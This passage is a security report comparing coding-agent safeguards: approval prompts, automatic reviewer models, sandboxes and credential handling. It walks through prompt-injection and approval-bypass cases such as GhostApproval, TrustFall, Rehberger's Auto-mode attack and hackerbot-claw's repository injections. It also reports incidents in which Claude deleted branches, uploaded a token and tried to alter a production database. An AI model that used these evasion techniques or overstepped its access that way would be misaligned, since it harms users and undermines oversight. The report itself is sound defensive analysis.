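
| Tool and mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading project files; commands on a read-only list | Prompt |
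| Claude Code, accept edits | Also edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder | Prompt |
| Claude Code, plan | Reading and exploring | No edits to source files until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code, Auto | Reading, most edits in the project, and whatever the automatic reviewer allows | The reviewer blocks them |
| Claude Code, don't ask | What Manual mode runs freely, plus actions under allow rules | Denied |
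| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Deny and ask rules still apply; a few actions, such as deleting critical folders, still bring up a prompt or a refusal |
| Codex, default for projects under version control | Reading, editing and running commands in the workspace, without network access | Prompt |
| Codex, read-only | Reading | Prompt |
| Codex, full access | Everything | No sandbox and no prompts |

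In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most shell commands, regardless of what they affect. Codex confines commands to the workspace and asks when one needs to go beyond it, so it can run a project's tests without a prompt. This reduces interruptions, but Codex also doesn't prompt when the agent writes a backdoor into the project's own code. Claude Code's Manual mode would show the user that edit, but the user might not read it.

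Claude Code now starts in Auto mode by default, but in June 2026 Codex still sent approval requests to the user and offered an automatic reviewer as an option.

The settings that skip approvals differ too. In Codex, a user can turn off the prompts but keep the sandbox, so the agent acts without asking but only within the sandbox's limits. Full access removes both the prompts and the sandbox. It also switches web search from OpenAI's stored copies of pages to live pages, so the agent reads more recent text from strangers, with neither safeguard to limit what an injection in that text can do.

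Claude Code's bypass mode removes approval prompts and safety checks, including those on files that control the repository or the agent. Anthropic says that it "offers no protection against prompt injection" and recommends it only in isolated environments such as containers. During planning in a terminal session where the user has made bypass available, the model still receives an instruction not to edit, but Claude Code no longer blocks edits the model attempts.

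Other tools have similar settings for turning off prompts, and some limits can still apply when prompts are off. In the Nx attack, for example, the malware switched off Gemini's prompts, but Gemini was still restricted to the workspace. A user who turns off prompts therefore needs to know whether any other limits remain.

### When a prompt stops an injection

A prompt stops a harmful action only if the user sees what the action really is, understands it and is willing to refuse.

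The agent may have written part of the approval prompt that the user relies on to check it. A Claude Code prompt shows a command and the agent's short description of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automatic reviewer doesn't receive these descriptions or the agent's other prose, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A user reading the prompt does see the description and could be persuaded by it.

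A command can be hard to understand even when the prompt shows it in full. Claude Code always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters because it can't analyze them itself. This is sensible, but it leaves the user to review the commands she is least likely to work through. A short command that starts a script can be just as hard to judge, because the prompt shows the script's name but not its contents, which is where any harmful code would be.

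Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best published evidence on users' willingness to refuse. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic post put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%, though the two figures may not cover comparable users or periods.

Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If one prompt in a thousand asked to approve a harmful action, a user who refused every harmful action and approved nearly everything else could also have an approval rate of about 97%. Plans also differ from individual actions because people often send a plan back just to improve it.

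In a controlled study, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and a developer might take more care with her own machine. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the dangerous command was easy to recognise, whereas an attacker would choose one that looks routine. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so the decline over a session may partly reflect differences between short and long sessions. It also published the study to argue for replacing prompts with Auto mode. Still, the result is so low that prompts would look like a strong defence only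 if it were wrong by a wide margin.

The worked example earlier in the report assumed that permissions would let half of the harmful actions through. If the user approved them as often as these testers did, the attack's chance of success would rise from 1.8% to 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.864 × 0.8, or about 3.1%. Her approval would then be less likely to stop the attack than any other step except the reading of the README.

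Many users never see the prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created their own allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, which allow almost as much. If those percentages are of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has effectively allowed any command, but if they are only of users with rules, about half have. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

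These figures predate the August 2026 change of default. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for one exact test command.

### When the tool's own check fails

Users' habits don't explain every failure. Sometimes the tool doesn't ask, or asks about something other than what it is going to do.

*Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (AWS, 2025) reports that Amazon Q could run some unsafe commands without confirmation. Common search and text commands could execute an attacker's code, and network diagnostic commands could leak data. Updates on 17 and 29 July 2025 made Q ask before running these commands. On 1 August, AWS also updated Kiro, its AI code editor, in which injected text could cause code to run through settings files without confirmation. That fix applies when Kiro runs in Supervised mode.

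In GhostApproval, which Wiz published in July 2026, the user approves a change to one file and the tool writes to another. The repository contains a symbolic link, which looks like an ordinary file but redirects to a file elsewhere on the machine. The Hacker News reports that six tools followed such links without properly checking them. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model correctly identified the real file in its reasoning, but the approval dialog showed only the harmless one. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before the user could answer, and Augment showed no dialog.

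| Tool | Vendor's response when Wiz published |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed |
| Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed |
| Augment | Acknowledged, not yet fixed |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged, not yet fixed |
| Claude Code | Anthropic disputed that it was a flaw; current versions showed a warning |

Wiz presented this as research, and there was no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack. Another security company, Adversa AI, had described the same pattern in May, also in six coding agents. The likely cause is a shared design habit of asking the user to approve a path without first checking where it leads, since two teams independently found the pattern in so many products.

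TrustFall, which Adversa AI also published in May 2026, concerns the trust dialog, the prompt a tool shows when the user first opens a folder. A repository can contain settings that name MCP servers and approve them in advance. Once the user accepts the dialog, the tool starts those servers with the user's permissions, before the model has read anything. TrustFall is therefore one of the configuration attacks described at the start of the report.

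Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* compares the trust dialogs of the four command-line tools the company tested. Gemini CLI listed the helper programs by name. Cursor CLI mentioned MCP in general terms, and Copilot CLI showed a general question about trust that didn't mention MCP. Claude Code asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it. An earlier version of Claude Code's dialog warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP switched off, but Anthropic removed that choice. In all four tools, trusting the folder was the default, so the user only had to press Enter. Claude Code shows no dialog when it runs on a build server.

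### Did the user choose, or did the tool fail to inform her?

Anthropic rejected both reports on similar grounds. It told Wiz that GhostApproval was "outside our threat model" because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. It told Adversa AI that accepting the trust dialog means consenting to everything the project contains, including its MCP servers.

There is a reasonable argument for this position. A developer who runs a stranger's installation script gives that stranger the same access, even without a coding agent. The tool has to stop asking for approval at some point, and it makes sense to stop once the user has said they trust the folder. Further prompts would also add to those that people already approve without much thought.

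Adversa AI accepts that trusting a folder is the right boundary, but objects that the dialog doesn't tell people enough about what they are agreeing to. Someone who opens an unfamiliar repository to inspect it with the agent's help may think she is only giving permission to read the files, when she is also giving permission to start programs. Wiz similarly calls GhostApproval a bypass of informed consent.

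Anthropic's case is weaker for GhostApproval than for TrustFall. In TrustFall, the MCP settings are part of the folder that the user trusted. In GhostApproval, the changed file is outside that folder, and Claude Code's own permission system treats the working folder as a boundary. If trusting the folder covered every consequence, there would also be no reason to ask the user to approve the edit. That approval doesn't help Anthropic's case much either, because the dialog misidentified the file being changed.

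Anthropic's figures on approvals, and its argument that many users click through prompts by reflex, are also hard to reconcile with treating a click as an informed decision to accept the risk.

Anthropic has moved Claude Code closer to what its critics wanted without first conceding that the old behaviour was a flaw. The company says it added a warning about symbolic links in early February, before Wiz's private report, as routine hardening. By October 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's editing tools refused to write to a path that was itself a symbolic link. If a linked folder leads a write outside the working folder, any prompt in Auto mode shows the file's real location.

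### Narrower rules, clearer dialogs and central settings

A user can limit the damage from allow rules by storing exact commands where possible. When part of a command has to vary, she can fix the words that determine what the program does and leave only the rest open. For example, a rule that lets Git display its log is much safer than one that allows every Git command. For a program that runs other programs, Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command. Claude Code helps a little by offering to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would cover.

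Rules should also expire. Claude Code's approval of file edits already ends with the session, and there is a good case for treating shell rules the same way, since they carry at least as much risk. Until tools remove old rules automatically, users have to review and delete them.

Narrow rules produce more prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. A user who replaces one broad rule with 50 separate decisions may pay little attention to the last of them. Narrow rules work better when something else reduces the number of routine prompts, such as a sandbox where harmless commands can run without approval.

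Based on GhostApproval, Wiz advises that a tool find a file's real destination before asking for approval, point out any write outside the project, and change nothing on disk until the user has answered. This is straightforward to implement because a harness can find out where a path leads. But the harness can't predict everything a program will do, so a prompt for an installation script can show the user what will start but not the full effect. Limits on what the script can access have to contain the effects that the prompt can't show.

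For unfamiliar repositories, the safest default is to let the agent read the files without starting any program they name. The tool could then show the command for each program and ask about it separately, with "no" already selected. Claude Code previously offered part of this protection through an option to trust a folder without enabling its MCP servers.

For some other project settings, Claude Code makes it easier for a repository to restrict the agent than to expand its powers. A repository's deny and ask rules take effect at once because they can only restrict the agent, but its allow rules wait until the user has trusted the folder. The project's settings also can't start a session in bypass mode or Auto mode. It would be useful to extend this principle to helper programs, so that a stranger's repository could reduce the agent's powers but not add to them without a specific decision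 by the user.

Companies can take some of these decisions away from individual developers. In Claude Code, administrators can use centrally managed settings to forbid bypass mode, ignore permission rules from other settings files and stop projects from approving MCP servers in advance. Neither users nor repositories can override these settings. Without managed settings or a company login, an extension the user has installed can approve even an action that a deny rule would block.

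Few companies seem to use this control well. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that his company hadn't often seen secure managed configurations and had seen the opposite. A developer working alone can block bypass mode in her own settings, but she can also remove the block when the prompts become tiresome.

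## Automatic review of actions by a second model

An automatic reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Developers introduced it partly because users had stopped reading approval prompts and partly because the prompts kept agents from working alone. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of OpenAI's Codex avoided the prompts. Some switched to full access, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI stored rules that allowed every command beginning with "python".

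Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic logged incidents in which Claude deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal cluster, and tried to alter a production database. The company tuned its reviewer mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. It expects the reviewer to block injected actions too, because the reviewer judges an action regardless of what caused it.

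The earlier study with 1,053 paid testers provides the best evidence for replacing approval prompts with automatic review. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and that its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

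### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

When the agent setting up the cloned repository proposes an action in Auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules. Reading and searching need no review, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect through version control. Shell commands, web fetches, calls to external tools and changes outside the project go to the reviewer unless a narrow allow rule covers them.

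The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. It first gives a one-word verdict, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs. Otherwise the reviewer reviews the same input again, this time reasoning in text, and can reverse its first verdict. In March 2026 the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

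Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the reviewer because an attacker's text arrives in them. For example, a file might tell the agent to upload the project's passwords to an outside address for validation. The agent may comply, but the reviewer never reads the file. It receives only a request to send passwords to an outside address, which the user didn't ask for.

Withholding tool outputs from the reviewer also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search result or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

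The reviewer's instructions contain more than 20 default block rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security settings, searching for usable credentials, running code from outside repositories and skipping reviews on shared systems. A few actions are exempt, such as installing packages the project already lists as requirements. The reviewer then checks whether the user authorised this particular action, since a related goal isn't enough. For example, a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. By August 2026, Anthropic had also made some blocks absolute. It designed Auto mode never to approve sending the user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do so has to change modes or run the command herself.

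By default, the reviewer treats only the repository the user is working in as trusted. This works better for the user's own project than for a newly cloned one, where a stranger may have written the list of required packages.

When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the decision, so a hijacked agent gets another try. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the miss rate in one of Anthropic's tests, the chance of at least one success would be 16% after three attempts and 69% after 20. Repeated attempts probably resemble each other, so the real chances should be lower. Claude Code limits the risk by handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When it runs without an interface, as on a build server, it stops instead.

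### How Codex's reviewer differs

According to *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex's reviewer has less to examine because it reviews only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as a network connection that the sandbox blocks or a change to a file outside the workspace. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that ran in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

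Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Through those outputs or its own read-only checks, which it rarely makes, it may see the contents of a script before approving it. Claude Code's reviewer can examine a script that the agent wrote, because the text appears in an earlier tool call, but by Anthropic's description it wouldn't receive the contents of a script that came with the repository. In the Codex design, however, an attacker's text can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

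Codex also tells the agent not to pursue a denied outcome by other means, and it ends the turn after three consecutive denials or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Neither reviewer examines ordinary edits inside the project, so neither would catch a backdoor that an injection leads the agent to add there.

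### How often reviewers are wrong

Both companies have published how often their reviewers miss dangerous actions and how often they raise false alarms, but on very different test sets. OpenAI reports the share of dangerous actions its reviewer caught, so the table shows the remainder as misses. Apollo Research, named in one row, is an AI safety company that attacked Claude Code's reviewer at Anthropic's request.

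| Reviewer | Test set | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with testers | 11% missed |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after fixes | 7% missed |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% missed |
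| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% missed |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% false alarms |
| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% denied |

The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. It could make the same error during an attack, by treating a broad request such as "set up this project" as consent to a harmful step that came from the attacker.

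OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate excludes injections aimed at deleting or tampering with data. With those included, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra cases weren't serious enough to block. They also report that people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Claude Code's reviewer gives a quick first verdict, which alone would block 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions. A second look cuts that to about four, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but it also raises the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

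If one dangerous action is added to the thousand, a reviewer with a 17% miss rate makes on average 0.83 correct blocks for every four false ones, so only about one block in six stops anything dangerous. If Claude Code asked the user about every block, the user would soon learn that most were mistakes. Sending the block back to the agent usually requires only a retry. Codex would interrupt even less often, because in OpenAI's snapshot only 72 of every 1,000 actions needed review, and 0.9% of 72 is less than one.

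### What the zero for Opus 5 covers

The most striking claim for Auto mode is the Opus 5 system card's browser result, given earlier, that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* repeated the figure and noted that it holds only with Auto mode on.

Anthropic ran that test in Claude Cowork, another of its products. The zero is a combined result for the model, the probes and the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't give a separate result for the reviewer, so how much the reviewer contributed is unknown.

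The card has no coding result for Auto mode because Anthropic added only the probes in the card's coding test.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs comes closer, because it ran in Claude Code and Codex. In July 2026, the testers made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto mode. However, the agents used a browser integration built for the test. Attacks also rarely succeeded in bypass mode without added safeguards, where Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so Auto mode had almost nothing to prevent.

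The Codex results give a better idea of what automatic review can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Some of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access switches off. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

### Attacks that got past automatic review

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* showed that a hostile repository could lead both Claude Code in Auto mode and Codex with automatic review to run an attacker's program. The institute says the attack worked repeatedly but gives no success rate. It contacted both companies, although their disclosure policies don't cover such attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* covers the demonstration and quotes no reply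 from either company.

The AI Now Institute concludes that an agent able to run arbitrary code shouldn't read untrusted data, and it questions whether AI agents help defenders on balance. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disputed the second point in Infosecurity Magazine. He too objects to a set-up in which one process reads untrusted text, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to guard it. But he considers this a design flaw that developers can address by separating those powers and adding stronger controls while the agent runs.

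In August, Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in Auto mode, according to Willison. The attack was closer to a poisoned environment than to an injection (see the start of the report), but it is still relevant here because Anthropic intends the reviewer to stop dangerous actions whatever their cause.

Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". The company called Auto mode a convenience feature and said it doesn't expect the best-effort classifier to catch a determined attack built from individually harmless steps. It said the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control of network traffic. Users can combine Auto mode with Claude Code's sandbox. OpenAI likewise warns that its reviewer doesn't guarantee security and should complement a well-designed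 sandbox.

Anthropic's reply is consistent with its study with testers. The reviewer can catch a much larger share of obvious dangers than people who click through approval prompts, and still fail against someone who has time to refine an attack.

### Warnings and binding blocks

When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the action doesn't run, even if the attacker's text has completely deceived the agent. The other safeguard, a probe that checks tool results, only causes the harness to add a warning to the agent's context when it flags a result. The model that has just read the attacker's text still decides what to do.

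The same difference appears when an agent hands part of its work to another agent. The reviewer can block the assignment before the second agent starts. After that agent finishes, the reviewer checks what it did in case an injection hijacked it. At that point, the reviewer can only attach a warning to the result.

A warning may not be enough, even when the model has evidence that something is wrong. In some runs of the AI Now Institute's demonstration, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 detected a mismatch in the repository but ran the program anyway. A block that the model can't override is therefore the stronger design for harm that the user can't undo, such as leaked keys. Warnings are more useful for detectors that raise too many false alarms to be allowed to block, because an unnecessary warning disrupts the task less than an unnecessary block.

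Binding blocks can also cause harm. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malware, but the reviewer, which had let the malware start, blocked the clean-up command. Willison doesn't explain why. The evidence of the compromise may have been in tool outputs, which the reviewer doesn't receive, so the command may have looked like an unexplained attempt to shut down a running program. The user needs a quick way to overrule such a block.

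### Why a second model is not an independent check

Anthropic argues that its two layers reinforce each other, because an attack has to get past the probes and then produce an action that looks safe to a reviewer that hasn't read the payload. This is a good defence against persuasive payloads, since the reviewer never receives their text. It is weaker when the action looks like a normal part of the task, because that appearance can mislead the reviewer as well as the agent.

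The study with testers contains evidence that people and a model can also share errors. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. They would have refused about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so some commands probably looked harmless to both. People who check only what the reviewer has approved would therefore catch fewer of its mistakes than their overall record suggests.

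Two models may share even more errors, especially if the same company trained them. A reviewer model from another company might help, but Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks transfer between companies' models.

Giving the reviewer facts that the attacker can't write seems more promising. Apollo Research's attacks at first got past Claude Code's reviewer 12% of the time. Anthropic lowered this to 7%, mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment, including whether a repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The reviewer now also checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. An attacker can write a README that makes publishing the code seem routine,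 but the wording doesn't change who can read the code once it's sent.

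## Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

Permission rules and automatic reviewers check a command before it runs. A sandbox restricts the process while it runs, so its limits still apply after an injection has gotten past both the model and the reviewer, even if the command does more than its name suggests. What the attacker can do then depends on which files the process can access, which sites it can contact and which credentials it can find.

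### How the operating system enforces the limits

When an agent runs a command in a sandbox, the operating system applies the restrictions to that command and to every program it starts, so an installation script can't get around them by launching another program.

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that checks what a process does against a list of rules. According to Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Cursor chose it because containers would have limited users to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but important programs such as Chrome still depend on it. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. Cursor combines two Linux kernel features, one to restrict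 file access and one to block unsafe requests to the system.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested site's name against an allow list. The sandbox blocks direct connections, so a program that doesn't use the proxy can't connect at all.

These limits apply only to shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, and so do MCP servers. If the user hides a file from sandboxed commands, the model can still try to read it with the file-reading tool, which follows the permission rules instead. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes a similar gap for Copilot. To put everything behind one boundary, a user has to run the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine.

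### What the sandboxes allow by default

The table gives the defaults for shell commands. The Codex and Cursor rows describe their documentation as of June and May 2026.

| Tool | Sandbox | Where commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Working folder and a temporary folder | No sites at first; a new site needs approval |
| Codex | On | Workspace | Off; a command that needs it requires approval |
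| Cursor | On | Workspace and temporary folders | A built-in list of common development sites |
| GitHub Copilot | Off until the user turns it on | Workspace and current folder | Open |

Cursor's documentation page *Terminal* describes network access as "blocked by default", but also says that the default network setting adds Cursor's own list of allowed sites, which includes github.com and the main package registries. A user who reads only the first statement will think her machine is more restricted than it is. Copilot's sandbox, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, restricts files but allows outbound connections unless the user changes the setting.

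Claude Code's network limit also depends on the permission mode. In bypass mode, sandboxed commands can reach any site the user hasn't specifically denied, unless she or her company has locked the allow list.

These defaults are weakest at restricting what an agent can read. In Claude Code and Cursor, a sandboxed command can read most files on the computer, and Anthropic warns that these include files holding credentials. Kilo, another coding agent, doesn't restrict reading at all. The sandboxes mainly prevent an agent from changing files outside the project and, where the network is limited, from sending data out.

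The agents also behave differently when the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux machine lacks a required package. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. A setting makes it exit instead, and anyone who depends on the sandbox should use that setting. Kilo does not run the tool. If the Linux kernel is too old, Cursor asks the user before each command. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that agents inside containers may lose their sandbox without notice.

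Sandboxes reduce approval prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither company explains how it made the comparison, and the figures measure different things, prompts in one case and stops in the other. Even a smaller reduction would help users pay attention to the prompts that remain.

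### One injected instruction in three settings

Suppose the README of the cloned repository contains an instruction to read the user's cloud access key and send it to an attacker's server, and the model obeys.

On a laptop where the agent has full access, nothing outside the model stops it from reading a key with the user's permissions and sending it over the user's network connection.

An agent in a sandbox without network access can still read the key if the sandbox allows the read access that Claude Code and Cursor give by default. The attack fails when the agent tries to send the key, because the process has no route to the attacker's server. By then the key is in the agent's context, so the model's provider has received it, but the attacker hasn't.

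The model may then request an exception to the limit. Codex sends requests for network access to the user or the automatic reviewer. In Claude Code, the model can retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user has to approve the retry unless an allow rule already matches the command. If the user had earlier allowed every command beginning with "curl", the upload would leave the sandbox without a prompt. Claude Code also has a strict setting that disables retries outside the sandbox.

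The attack on the cloud key fails at the first step in a container that holds only the project and a token for one repository, because the key isn't there to read. The agent can still find the token, and if the container has open network access, it can send the token to the attacker, who can then do whatever the token permits in that repository until someone revokes it. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project could steal anything available inside, including Codex's own credentials.

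The container and the network limit protect different things, so they work best together. With both in place, the agent would find only the token and couldn't send it to the stranger's server.

### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

If a sandbox limits file access but not network access, an injected command can send out any data it can read. If it limits network access but not file access, the command can edit files that later take effect outside the sandbox, such as the script that runs when a terminal window opens or the agent's own settings. Anthropic therefore considers a sandbox effective only if it limits both.

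Some files of this kind are in the working folder, where the agent has to be able to write. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to its own settings, the files that name MCP servers and the scripts that Git runs automatically. The user can't exempt individual files from this block, but can turn off all the file limits. Codex similarly makes its own configuration folder and Git's folder read-only.

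The project's own code can't have this protection, because editing it is the agent's job. Any backdoor the agent adds there runs with the user's full permissions once she starts the program in her own terminal.

### How an allowed site can carry data out

An allow list controls which sites a command can connect to, but a site that is safe to download from may also accept uploads. A coding agent often needs GitHub to fetch code, for example, but anyone can open an account there and receive data. The Nx malware published its victims' secrets on GitHub, so a network policy that allowed full access to GitHub wouldn't have prevented the theft.

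Anthropic's documentation names github.com as a site through which data can be stolen. By default, Anthropic's proxy checks only the site's name and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. It also gets the name from the connecting program, which may allow a program to disguise its real destination. A company can replace the proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic, but must then run that proxy and install its certificate on each machine.

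Besides creating a risk of data theft, an allowed service may let the agent deploy software or change other systems, according to VS Code's security guide. So the agent's credentials for a service matter as much as whether it can reach the service.

OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex is stricter than most of the defaults above. OpenAI says it requires the sandbox, allows a set of expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A user can apply the same principle by allowing only the package registry her project needs instead of a long general list.

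### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A process can't leak a credential it never had. Claude Code has an option that hides a credential from sandboxed commands but still lets them use it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value on requests to sites the user has chosen. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it elsewhere. An injected command can still use the credential at the chosen sites, so a token that can delete repositories remains dangerous.

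With this option, the user has to name each credential to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list. On macOS, Claude Code blocks credential files entirely instead of substituting a placeholder, so programs that need those files to log in stop working.

Claude Code's web version applies the same idea to Git. The user's real Git credentials stay outside the sandbox, and the agent has a credential that works only with a proxy. Before forwarding a request to GitHub, the proxy checks details such as whether the agent is pushing to the branch set for the session. A hijacked agent could still push bad code to that branch, but it couldn't use its credential to change the user's other projects.

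### Why version control can't undo a leak

If an injected command deletes the project, version control can restore everything the user had committed, as long as the history survives. Codex's sandbox makes that history read-only, so a sandboxed command can't erase it. Claude Code's sandbox protects only parts of the folder where Git stores the history, so its users are safer keeping a copy on another machine.

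Version control can't undo the leak of a secret, because restoring a file doesn't remove the attacker's copy. VS Code's guide advises users to revoke or replace exposed credentials through the service that issued them. This prevents further use of the credentials but doesn't reverse what the attacker has already done with them, and private source code and customer data can't be revoked or replaced this way. A user who can set only one strict limit should usually restrict the agent's ability to send data.

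### Agents on build servers

A build server runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows on GitHub, when someone opens an issue or proposes a change. Many projects now include an agent in these workflows to sort issues or review code. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) counts more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's package for running Claude Code on GitHub.

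Three conditions make these agents attractive targets. Nobody is present to answer an approval prompt, and Claude Code shows no trust dialog in these workflows. On a public repository, strangers write the text that the agent reads. The workflow also holds a repository token, whose permissions largely determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do.

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, began attacking such workflows. Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog, a monitoring company that was one of the targets, report that the bot opened two issues containing instructions for the agent that assigns issues to teams. In one, it told the agent to label every open issue, and in the other, to change the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The agent, which also ran on Claude, recognised both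 as manipulation and continued sorting the issues.

Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes a harder test at another project, where the bot proposed replacing the project's CLAUDE.md and the workflow loaded the new version as trusted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow them and warned the maintainers, and did so again when the bot disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines. The workflow also limited the agent to a few commands for reading pull requests and issues and posting comments, so it couldn't have changed the code, but it could have posted the false approval that the bot wanted.

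These four refusals show that a current model can resist an injection even in a rules file, but they don't reliably show how often it will. The instructions at Datadog were obviously suspicious, and a stranger can keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of hijacking Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance of hijacking the older Sonnet 4.5. The bot made six attempts against one popular project in 18 hours, using malicious code instead of an injection, and the last two succeeded.

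### How the token set the damage

The bot did most of its harm without prompt injection, by getting workflows to run its code directly. But an agent on the same server could have used the same token if an injection had hijacked it.

At Datadog, a workflow mishandled the names of changed files and ran the bot's code. The workflow's token could write to the repository, but Datadog's rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted changes to release tags and stopped workflows from approving pull requests. The bot added a new branch with a harmless commit. Hamsen and colleagues found no critical secrets that the bot could access.

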